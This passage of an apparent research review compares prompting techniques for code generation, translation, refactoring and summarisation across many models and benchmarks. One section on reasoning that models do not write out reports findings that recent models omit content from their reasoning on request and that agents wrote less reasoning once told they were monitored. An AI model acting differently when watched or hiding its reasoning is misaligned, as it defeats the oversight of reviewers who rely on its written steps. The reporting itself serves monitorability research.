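advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the comparison provides no training signal.

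R1-Zero's training rewarded only the final answer and the format, not the quality of its reasoning. Its answers still grew steadily longer during training, and it checked its work and tried a second approach more often, presumably because such answers were more often right. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Every training prompt also included an instruction to write the reasoning before the answer, so a programmer who adds "think step by step" is repeating something the model was already trained to do.

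This training did much less for code editing. On Aider-Polyglot, a benchmark in which models complete programming exercises by editing files, R1-Zero scored only 12.2%, while the finished R1 model scored 53.3% after further stages of training. The largest jump, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came when the team added general text and software engineering data, so editing evidently requires skills that models don't learn from practice on checkable problems.

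### Old techniques on GPT-4o and o1-mini

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering in Software Engineering?*, took 11 published techniques, most of them developed on older models, and ran them on GPT-4o and on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They averaged three runs of each. These are the pass@1 scores on the 164 problems of HumanEval, which ask for new code:

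| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Self-collaboration (analyst, coder and tester) | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| AgentCoder (writes and runs tests) | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| LDB (tracks variables as the code runs) | 94.5% | 96.3% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised o1-mini's score by 0.2 points, or one more correct answer out of 492 over three runs. Wang and colleagues gave o1-mini steps written by GPT-4o, because OpenAI blocked prompts that asked o1-mini for its own chain of thought. The result therefore shows that o1-mini gained almost nothing from a weaker model's plan, which is less surprising than if its own plan hadn't helped.

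The three more elaborate methods did better, and their advantage came from running code. Without test feedback and repeated attempts, AgentCoder's score fell to 87.8% with GPT-4o and 89.6% with o1-mini, both below the zero-shot scores. The other two methods fell to within about a point of zero-shot.

An elaborate prompt can also make a model's answer worse. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that detects nested brackets, and o1-mini solved it only with the zero-shot prompt, after 32 reasoning steps in 35 seconds. With AgentCoder or Self-collaboration, it overlooked special cases.

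HumanEval leaves little room for improvement, since o1-mini failed only about ten problems. Nearly 40% of those failures occurred because the scoring script couldn't process the answer's format. They account for about 2.4 points, as much as the best method gained. Some of these answers rewrote code that the prompt meant to stay fixed, which is a serious fault in code editing. Wang and colleagues recommend telling a reasoning model exactly what to preserve and what to return. Zhu and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind in 2026, a request to preserve the original code, and it helped.

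### One example and 72 points

The translation results contain what looks like a huge effect of a worked example. The table shows the share of test cases that the translated functions passed:

| Prompt | Java to Python, GPT-4o | Java to Python, o1-mini | Python to Java, GPT-4o | Python to Java, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 94.7% | 94.3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| One example | 94.4% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 80.3% |
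| Summary of the code first | 94.1% | 94.3% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Repeated repair with test results | 97.1% | 97.8% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

In Python-to-Java translation, one example raised o1-mini's score by 71.8 points. Without it, the models tended to return a whole Java class when the scoring script required a single function. In Java-to-Python translation, where format caused no such problem, the example changed the scores by −0.3 and +1.1 points. So when the instruction doesn't specify the output format, a reasoning model can need an example as much as GPT-3.5 did. A fairer zero-shot prompt would have asked for one function without a surrounding class.

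Summarising the code before translating it is a form of chain-of-thought, and it barely improved o1-mini's score. GPT-4o's jump from 0% to 66.0% must also be largely due to format, since it could already translate most of these functions once it had an example. The score in the last row is somewhat inflated because that method repaired its translations using the tests that determined its score.

A GPT model rated 250 code summaries per language on a scale from 1 to 5. Four worked examples raised GPT-4o's average from 4.14 to 4.19 for Java and from 3.71 to 3.89 for Python, but lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 4.15 for Java and from 4.12 to 4.00 for Python. The other four techniques also raised GPT-4o's average and lowered o1-mini's in both languages. These comparisons share their zero-shot baselines, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate results would be.

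Format may explain part of the losses here too. o1-mini often described its reasoning when the prompt asked for a short comment. With chain-of-thought prompting, its visible answers for Java averaged more than 1,000 tokens, while the human-written comments averaged 37.

### What the longer prompts cost

A worked example adds text to the input, which is usually cheap. With o1-mini, it also increased the amount of reasoning, which users pay for as output:

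| Task | Reasoning tokens, zero-shot | Reasoning tokens, with examples | Time, zero-shot | Time, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 402 | 632 | 6.5 s | 9.1 s |
| Python to Java | 478 | 672 | 8.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Java summaries | 210 | 303 | 3.1 s | 4.0 s |
| Python summaries | 240 | 345 | 2.9 s | 10.8 s |

Reasoning increased by 41% to 57%, even though the visible answers became shorter in all four cases. The Python summaries took disproportionately long for their number of tokens, which may reflect a slow server.

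By contrast, the steps written by GPT-4o reduced o1-mini's hidden reasoning on HumanEval from 636 to 540 tokens, so the supplied plan seems to have replaced some of the model's own planning. But the visible output grew from 920 to 1,269 tokens, and the average time rose from 9.6 to 13.2 seconds. Counting both hidden and visible tokens, the user paid for 16% more output and got practically the same code.

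Elaborate methods can use far more tokens. UniTrans has the model write test cases for a translation and then use them to guide and repair its code. When translating Java to Python, o1-mini used 8,836 reasoning tokens with this method, 22 times as many as with the zero-shot prompt, and its score fell from 94.3% to 90.8%. Wang and colleagues found that the generated tests were sometimes wrong or incomplete. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning phase that such tests could mislead, scored 94.9% with the same method, about the same as without it.

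### Do examples hurt reasoning models?

Guo, Yang and colleagues state that few-shot prompts consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance. They advise users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format, and leave out examples. OpenAI similarly advised against complex prompts for its o1 models.

The DeepSeek paper gives no figures for the loss and doesn't name the tasks or the examples. Its main results table labels one reading test as three-shot but has no zero-shot score for comparison. The warning is useful because it comes from people who know the model well, but it doesn't show whether adding an example lowers a score by one point or ten, or whether examples hurt code edits at all.

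In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used high-quality reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 as the worked examples, so that bad examples couldn't explain a loss in accuracy. Adding more examples still consistently lowered accuracy. They then had models turn the examples into explicit, reusable insights before applying them to the new problem, which raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME by 14.0 points. The gain for o1-mini was 2.7 points on the AIME, less than one problem in a competition with 30 a year. GPT-4.1 wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, so it had more to gain from a procedure that made it do so.

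*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), also on mathematics, reports a milder result. Recent strong models did no better when given examples with written steps than when asked for steps without any examples. The examples mainly set the output format, and the models tended to ignore the reasoning in them. Weaker models could still benefit from such examples.

Both accounts concern examples of how to reason. An example of an edit usually contains other information, such as a project's naming conventions or the kind of change a reviewer wants, which a model can't work out by thinking longer. This would explain why, in Santana Junior and colleagues' comparison of 14 techniques, the reasoning model o3-mini did best with retrieved examples on test assertions and translation but with the plain prompt on bug fixing. The caveat about resemblance to the reference text also applies to o3-mini's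 gains.

As a rule of thumb, an example is worth including in a prompt for a reasoning model if it provides information the model couldn't otherwise have, but probably not if it only demonstrates how to solve that sort of problem.

### Added context can shorten the reasoning

One possible reason for the losses is that extra text makes a model stop reasoning earlier. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone and with irrelevant material around them. The material was a long passage of Shakespeare, an unrelated problem earlier in the chat, or a second problem in the same prompt. These are the results for two open models on 1,055 coding problems from LiveCodeBench:

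| Context | Qwen3.5-27B solved | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b solved | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| After Shakespeare | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
| After another problem in the chat | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |
| Two problems at once | 78% and 78% | 16,302 | 51% and 86% | 7,675 |

When the chat already contained another problem, Qwen's reasoning shrank to little more than a quarter of its usual length, and each model's score fell by six points. The much longer passage of Shakespeare did less damage, so the amount of added text can't fully explain the effect.

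The models understood the task. When they mentioned Shakespeare in their reasoning, they dismissed it and moved on. They mainly cut back on checking. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer (698 instead of 797), while its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter.

Rodionov and colleagues confirmed this by cutting off the last 64 tokens of finished reasoning and letting the model continue. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. This rose to 46% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became rarer. In a code edit, a model might use this late checking to try the boundary case it had missed, such as an order of exactly 5000 cents.

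There are some reasons to suspect that worked examples have the same effect. Programmers often send examples as earlier turns in a chat, with the old code as the user's message and the edited code as the model's reply, which closely resembles the condition that shortened Qwen's reasoning most. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens, about the length of one code example, cut the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B on MATH-500 by 18%. Added text from the same field as the problem also lowered accuracy about as much as text from another field. On olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 73.8% with no added text, 64.0% after Shakespeare, and 63.5% after mathematical lemmas and their proofs.

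But the lemmas weren't chosen to help with the particular problems, and Rodionov and colleagues did not test context that was directly useful. In the o1-mini results, by contrast, relevant examples made the model reason for longer. Its reasoning was only a few hundred tokens long to begin with, so it may have included little checking that the examples could reduce. It is also a much older model than the ones in *Reasoning Shift*.

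A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a current model the same edits with no example, a relevant example, and an unrelated example of equal length, then record the reasoning tokens and the pass rate. They should also compare putting the examples in a single message with putting them in earlier chat turns. If the examples cause problems only in earlier turns, programmers could keep them and send everything in a single message.

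### Asking for more effort

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how long they reason, but a programmer could also ask for more effort in the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues tried this with an instruction used for the maximum effort level of DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model. The instruction is to break the problem down fully, test the logic against edge cases, and write out every step and rejected idea. The ordinary prompt already included a request for step-by-step reasoning, so they compared a brief request with a very insistent one.

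On 400 olympiad problems without added text, the insistent version changed accuracy from 74.5% to 74.4% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 72.7% to 73.8% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 73.8% to 73.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Gemma and gpt-oss wrote about 15% more reasoning, but Qwen wrote no more. With Shakespeare added to the prompt, Qwen and Gemma gained three or four points and gpt-oss lost two. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so even those changes are hard to interpret.

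Removing the irrelevant text helped more than telling the model to check its work. The researchers took reasoning that models had written with Shakespeare in the prompt and added a sentence telling them to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when Shakespeare stayed in the prompt. When they removed it, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to Gemma's score on the problems alone. Starting a new chat for an unrelated edit is therefore likely to help more than asking the model to think harder.

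Longer reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model to reason at almost the same length even with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Adding that text still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%.

Turning reasoning on can matter far more than how the prompt asks for it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it more than doubled the share of real Python bugs that Qwen3-32B fixed. The benefit depends on the problem. Wang and colleagues counted the reasoning steps that ChatGPT's website displayed for o1-mini. The model did 16.67% better than GPT-4o on problems with five or more steps, but only 2.89% better on the others. Code summaries averaged 1.38 steps, so they needed little reasoning.

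Specific instructions can still help when generic ones don't. Klepl and colleagues' optimisation hints helped GPT-5.1, and the repair process helped GPT-5.4 with outdated tests. Both contained knowledge about the task, which "think step by step" does not.

### Reasoning that models don't write out

Even the steps a reasoning model writes by default are becoming less necessary for some problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how easily people can oversee frontier models. One of the institute's tests measured the hardest mathematics a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models in the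 test was about 6 minutes.

These results suggest that newer models can do much more calculation before choosing each token than earlier ones. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI link this ability to better base models, meaning models that predict text more accurately before any training to reason (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Some changes in model design also improve it.

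The institute's figure comes from mathematics, and code edits have other difficulties, such as keeping track of many files. Still, if a model can solve a math problem that takes a student 40 minutes without writing out the steps, it can probably trace a short loop that way too. Prompts that ask for a written trace helped the Qwen2.5 models a great deal. Repeating that experiment on a 2026 model with its reasoning turned off would show how much of the gain remains.

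This also makes written steps less useful to someone reviewing an edit. A model that can find an off-by-one error without writing anything down may leave the decisive step out of its explanation. The institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. A reviewer who wants to know whether the boundary case is right should test it.

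## Do these prompts improve explanations of code?

Worked examples make a model's explanations more like the comments developers write, which raises similarity scores a lot. Ratings from people or other models improve less, and sometimes get worse. Asking for more detail makes explanations longer, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate.

### Three kinds of explanation

Take the corrected version of the page-count function from the discussion of written steps:

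```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return (items + size - 1) // size
```

A programmer could ask for at least three kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Example | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| One-line summary | "Return the number of pages needed to show all items." | It is true and short. |
| Line-by-line account for a learner | "Adding `size - 1` first makes `//` round up, so 9 items at 4 per page give 12 // 4 = 3 pages." | It covers every step the learner might not understand. |
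| Explanation of a change | "Count a partly filled last page, which the old version left out." | It covers what changed and why. |

The explanation written for a learner would be tedious as a comment in a real project, and the summary wouldn't teach a beginner anything about rounding. Most of the research is on short summaries. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, 22 of which had models describe single functions.

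### The early gains with Codex

Worked examples seemed essential in the first results. In *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, Ahmed and Devanbu (2022) gave Codex a series of functions, each followed by its comment, and then a new function to describe. Across six programming languages, the average BLEU score was 2.96 with no example, 6.22 with one and 21.22 with ten. CodeT5, a smaller model fine-tuned on at least 24,000 examples per language, scored 19.55.

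The score without examples is weak evidence of whether Codex understood the code. Codex had to write the description after the function, but in the public code it was trained on, the description usually comes first. The prompt also seems to have contained no instruction, only the function and a marker for the start of a comment.

In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the same version of Codex an instruction such as "Describe the functionality of the method". Without examples, it averaged 21.2 on BLEU. The datasets differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a plain instruction probably gave much of the benefit that Ahmed and Devanbu got from ten examples.

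Geng and colleagues asked for five types of comment on Java methods, covering what a method does, why it exists, how to use it, how it works, and what properties it has. They ran each setting 100 times. These are the average BLEU scores on the larger of their two datasets:

| Number of examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | |
| One | 23.1 | 37.8 |
| Five | 27.4 | 44.9 |
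| Ten | 33.4 | 65.9 |

One similar example did better than ten random ones. For comments on a method's properties, ten similar examples raised BLEU to 86.3. Two people describing the same method independently would rarely use such similar wording, so many of the retrieved comments were probably near-copies of the reference.

One published case does show a gain in accuracy. With random examples, Codex described the method `playPrevious` as "Plays the next song or video". With similar examples, it wrote "Plays the previous video in your playlist", which is correct. The most similar example had the comment "Play the first item", and Geng and colleagues suggest that this example led Codex to take the adjective from the method's name. Relying on the name helps when it is accurate, but would produce a false summary if someone had changed the code and kept the old name.

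### Examples from the same project

Projects have their own vocabulary and commenting habits, so an example from the same project should help more than an example from a different one. Ahmed and Devanbu tested this on eight projects, taking examples only from functions older than the one the model had to describe. Average BLEU rose from 21.74 with ten examples from other projects to 24.37 with ten from the same project.

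Much of that gain comes from one project, a library for map data, whose score rose by 12.5 points. The other seven gained an average of 1.2 points. Ahmed and Devanbu cite earlier work finding that people tend to notice a difference above about two BLEU points, and only three of the eight projects gained that much.

*CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with newer models on 8,225 functions from ten Python projects. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, whose BLEU score rose from 5.57% without examples to 20.35% with one. The score more than tripled, an increase of 14.78 percentage points, which the paper reports as 14.78%.

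More examples usually made the summaries less similar to the developers' comments. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, gpt-oss-120b scored 32.67% with one example and 20.75% with five. One example was best for nearly every model and metric. Hu and colleagues conclude that it was best for all of them, but Qwen-Coder-Plus had a slightly higher BLEU score with two examples than with one (12.15% against 11.31%).

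Codex needed ten examples in 2022, perhaps because it had to infer the task from them. Newer models can already write summaries, so one example may be enough to show the house style.

*CL4SE* also includes a separate test of code generation on 636 programming problems, with examples that explain their solutions. One or two examples often did better than three to five there too, but not for every model:

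| Model | No example | One | Two | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.9% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.2% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 53.5% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 59.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.5% | 76.7% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

gpt-oss-120b did best with four examples, and Qwen3-Max did best with none. Each pass rate has a standard error of nearly two points, so most of the differences between one example and five are too small to settle the question. The table does suggest that the first example matters much more than the fifth.

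### Two true summaries, one high score

As with the retrieved test assertions, a higher BLEU score may show only that the model has adopted a project's style. Suppose the developer's comment on `page_count` is the summary given earlier, "Return the number of pages needed to show all items." Here are two other true summaries:

- "Return the number of pages needed to hold all items."
- "Calculates how many pages a list fills, including a partly filled last page."

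With punctuation ignored, the first summary has a BLEU score of 71. The second tells the reader more but scores 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the developer's comment. A false summary, "Return the number of items needed to show all pages", scores 56.

One example from the same project, such as "Return the number of rows in the table", could lead a model to write the first summary instead of the second. That would raise the score by 71 points without changing how well the model understood the code. This could explain much of the result for gpt-oss-120b, and Hu and colleagues agree that the examples mainly improved format and terminology.

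They also conclude that the summaries were already accurate without examples, because adding examples raised BERTScore only from 85.97% to 88.02%. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, in this case the summary and the developer's comment. A small change in that score doesn't establish that a summary is true, and the paper includes no direct check of the summaries against the code.

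Some prompts pass on a style without using a real developer's comment. In *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation*, the prompt includes a smaller model's summary of the same function. Adding this summary improved scores on all five similarity metrics for all four large models tested. The summary may have supplied facts about the function, but it may also have supplied the length and phrasing that score well on the metrics. The study also tested shorter answers, and answers without phrases that refer to the act of summarising, which suggests that the researchers had the same concern.

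### What happens when someone judges the summaries

Sun, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked the metrics against people. Fifteen volunteers with programming experience rated summaries of 150 functions from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. These are the results for Java:

| Author of the summary | BLEU | BERTScore | Average human rating |
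|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat-β | 18.95 | 88.69 | 3.18 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13.00 | 87.94 | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.49 | 87.73 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 | 9.46 | 86.72 | 4.17 |
| Developer | (reference) | (reference) | 3.19 |

For Java, Python and C, BLEU ranks the four models in exactly the reverse of the human order. On Java, BERTScore matches the human ranking no better than BLEU does. The volunteers had a low opinion of the developers' comments, so they gave a model little credit for writing similar ones.

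Sun and colleagues then needed a judge for a larger experiment. They found that ratings by GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers better than any other automatic method did, although the agreement was only moderate (correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.65 for most models). GPT-4 rated summaries of 600 functions, written with five different prompts:

- The zero-shot prompt asked for a short comment in one sentence.
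- The few-shot prompt added four examples.
- The chain-of-thought prompt first asked five questions about the code, then asked for one sentence based on the answers.
- The critique prompt had the model find problems with its comment and improve it.
- The expert prompt had the model describe a suitable expert, then used that description as a persona.

Here are the ratings, averaged over the three languages:

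| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Critique | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.27 | 3.81 | 3.24 | 2.10 | 2.73 |
| StarChat-β | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.90 | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 | 4.49 | 4.24 | 4.54 | 4.40 | 4.42 |

Examples helped only CodeLlama. They may have lowered the other models' ratings because they were human-written comments of the kind that the volunteers had rated only slightly above 3. A model that writes better comments than its examples could write worse ones by imitating them. If this is right, hand-picked examples could work better than examples taken from a large collection, but the experiment didn't test that.

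GPT-4 may also favour its own writing style, which would make imitation of human comments look worse than it is. A second round of human ratings, this time comparing prompts, would have settled this.

### What developers and students want

In *Can Developers Prompt?* (Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej, 2024), 20 professional developers and 30 students used GPT-4 to generate documentation for two Python functions. Half wrote their own prompts, and the others clicked a button that sent a fixed prompt with three examples.

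The students who used the fixed prompt rated its output as significantly more readable, more concise and more helpful than the other students rated theirs. The professionals liked the freedom to write their own prompts, and some got better documentation just by including the word "Docstring", the name of Python's standard format for comments on functions. The word may have given GPT-4 much of the information that the examples would have.

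The fixed prompt also had the advantages of a template for the comment and examples from the same project as the two functions. Kruse and colleagues set out to compare developers' prompts with a carefully prepared one, so we can't tell from their results how much the examples contributed. The comparison between professionals is also uneven, because those with the fixed prompt had more Python experience (an average of 4.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.7).

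Studies seem to conflict on whether students like line-by-line explanations of code. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), students found GPT-3's explanations more accurate and easier to understand than those by other students. They preferred line-by-line explanations that covered both what a function is for and how it works. But in *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (2022), a study of an online textbook for a programming course, students opened the line-by-line explanations most often but rated them least useful. They preferred summaries and lists of the concepts involved.

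Students in the first study described what a good explanation contains, while those in the second rated explanations they had just read, some of them for code they already understood. Students may consider line-by-line explanations useful in principle but find them dull when they already understand the code.

The textbook study also looked at explanations that students rated 1 or 2 out of 5. Almost all of them were correct, but students disliked them because they dwelt on trivial details, were the wrong type, or mixed code with text. For these readers, a prompt that specifies the right type of explanation could help more than one that makes the model more accurate.

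### More detail, more length, the same accuracy

Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, measured accuracy and length separately. They worded their requests in 14 ways and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using programs typical of introductory courses. Two graduate students then graded a sample of 200 explanations. They judged 93% correct, 82% complete and 58% concise. These are the results for five of the prompts:

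| Request | Correct | Complete | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you explain this code?" | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| "Can you summarize this code?" | 86% | 43% | 93% |
| "Can you explain this code at statement level?" | 100% | 86% | 39% |
| Line by line, as a bulleted list | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A detailed explanation of its purpose | 96% | 100% | 46% |

The prompt's wording clearly affects how complete and concise an explanation is, and a summary can be expected to leave things out. The differences in correctness could easily be due to chance, because the graders saw only about 14 explanations per prompt, so one mistake lowers the score by about seven points.

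Longer answers were no more accurate than shorter ones. The four prompts with the longest answers, averaging more than 300 tokens, produced correct explanations 86% to 96% of the time. The four with the shortest answers did so 86% to 100% of the time. (Two rows of the paper's table of lengths seem to be swapped, but both prompts scored 86%, so this doesn't affect the comparison.) The sampling temperature mattered more than the prompt. At a temperature of 0, 98% of the explanations were correct, compared with 71% at 1.5.

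A line-by-line explanation also has more places for mistakes. If each line has a 97% chance of being right, a ten-line explanation has only a 74% chance of containing no mistakes. An earlier study of step-by-step explanations, cited by Oli and colleagues, found that 90% covered all parts of the code but only 67% were correct.

None of this tests chain-of-thought prompting, though the experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest. Their chain-of-thought prompt asked for a single sentence, so longer answers are unlikely to explain its gains. Those gains were only 0.05 points for GPT-4 and 0.09 for StarChat-β, and GPT-3.5's score fell by 0.53. But GPT-4 gave each summary a single rating for accuracy, concision and helpfulness, so a prompt could have made summaries more accurate and less concise without changing the rating.

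Farjana and colleagues are more positive about chain-of-thought, but only five of the 29 studies in their review used it, and several of those combined it with other help. In one of these studies, questions about the code's structure and purpose made summaries more robust to renamed variables. This is encouraging because a model that follows the code's logic should depend less on names.

Another study in the review reports a truthfulness score of about 95.7% for a system called DocAgent. The score is based on whether the parts of the program mentioned in the documentation exist. It would catch an invented function but not a false statement about a real one, such as a statement that `page_count` rounds down. DocAgent also looks up related code and has a separate component check the text, so the result can't be credited to written reasoning alone.

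So far, there is no good evidence that asking for steps makes a model's explanations more accurate. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and step-by-step prompts did help similar models predict what code returns. Summarizing code may require less of that ability, since a model can often describe a function correctly from its name and a superficial reading of the code.

### Explaining a change

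Examples seem to help more with commit messages, which record what a change does and, ideally, why. Farjana and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which commit messages generated without examples in the prompt varied a lot with small changes to its wording, such as a different persona. Adding retrieved examples made the output more stable, and prompts with 16 examples consistently did better than prompts with one or none.

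The reason for a change often isn't in the code, and an example from another commit won't show it. Other studies in the review gave models more information about the change itself, such as the bug report or discussion that led to it. In one, GPT-4 alternated between reasoning and looking up this material, and its commit messages were in some respects better than those written by people. In another, Imani and colleagues put all the available context into a single zero-shot prompt and reported substantial gains over more complex prompting schemes.

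A programmer who wants a good commit message should include the bug report in the prompt, if there is one. The two versions of `page_count` show that the division now rounds up, but not that a customer complained about a missing last page.

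## How large are these effects beside other choices?

Adding a worked example or asking for steps usually changes a pass rate by a few points. Naming the change, showing the model its failed tests or switching to a better model can change it by ten points or more. Retrieved examples are the main exception and have sometimes had effects that large.

### Naming the refactoring and narrowing the search

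Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, tested how much the prompt affects a model's choice of what to refactor. They took 180 refactorings from 20 Java projects, such as renaming a method or moving an expression into a variable, and undid each one by hand. They then gave the model the whole file and counted a success if it applied the same kind of refactoring to the same piece of code.

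| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Refactor this file | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Type of refactoring named | 52.2% | 21.1% |
| Reason for it and retrieved examples added | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Only the relevant part of the file shown | 86.7% | Not tested |

The first row understates how well the bare request worked. In a sample of 54 outputs from that prompt, the two models made 112 refactorings, and the researchers judged 86 of them beneficial, though they usually weren't the ones the developers had made.

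The prompts in the last two rows depend on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues first sorted the 180 refactorings by the reason behind each, then wrote prompts and cut down the files to match. For a method with a misleading name, GPT-4 was given only that method and asked to look for that kind of naming problem. A programmer who can write such a prompt has already found the problem. Naming the type of refactoring is more realistic, because a programmer could try each type in turn, but human evaluators considered 230 of the 731 refactorings GPT-4 proposed of the named types unnecessary.

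Even when the prompt specified exactly what to refactor, 13 of GPT-4's 176 solutions changed the code's behaviour or contained syntax errors. Liu and colleagues therefore built a tool that detects which refactorings the model made and repeats them on the original code with a conventional refactoring program. It reproduced 94.3% of the refactorings and avoided all the faulty edits, which no prompt in these experiments achieved.

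### Context, effort and model choice

Programmers' real requests are often too short to understand without the code. In one EDIT-Bench problem, the whole instruction is "remove", and the right edit is to fix the functions that remove vertices and edges from a graph. Chi and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the model which code the user had highlighted, and then where the cursor was. These are the pass@1 scores:

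| Model | Code only | With highlight | With highlight and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |

The highlight helped five of the seven models, but the average gain was only 0.7 points. Adding the cursor position lowered the average by 1.4 points, mostly because of GLM-4.6. Unlike the code-only prompt, the highlight prompt also included an instruction to leave the rest of the code unchanged, so the small gain may not come from the highlight alone. The 540 problems are 108 problems in five language versions, so differences of two or three points are hard to distinguish from noise.

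Reasoning effort had equally mixed effects. On Chi and colleagues' leaderboard, as of January 2026, the high setting raised GPT-5's score by 3.5 points over the default and o4-mini's by 0.9, but lowered o3-mini's by 3.5.

Model choice mattered far more. The leaderboard's 44 entries range from 29.1% for GLM-4.5 to 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Few programmers would choose between those two, but first and tenth place are still 10.9 points apart. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored five points below Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 at its default setting scored below GPT-4o. The leaderboard has no models from 2026, so the gaps may differ among current models.

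### Revising after a failed test

In the Extract Method study mentioned earlier, "one-shot" does mean one worked example. The alternative, repeated criticism and revision, starts with a zero-shot attempt, and if the result fails its tests, the model receives the errors and tries again. The criticism therefore comes from running the code, not from the model's own opinion of it. *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* reports these pass rates on 840 Python programs:

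| Model | Zero-shot | One worked example | Revision after failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 70.6% | 74.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68.6% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 47.2% | 50.3% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

The example added 0.2 to 3.7 points, and revision added 3.2 to 16.6. But the same tests guided the revisions and determined the final score, and the example prompt got only one attempt.

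The same issue affects SAFEdit, which divides an edit among three agents, all running on GPT-4.1. A planner lists the required changes without writing code, an editor carries them out, and a verifier runs the tests. If any fail, the editor gets a structured report and tries again, up to three times. Tarshish and colleagues report a 68.6% success rate on 445 EDIT-Bench tasks, compared with 60.0% for a single agent that used the same model and could also run the tests.

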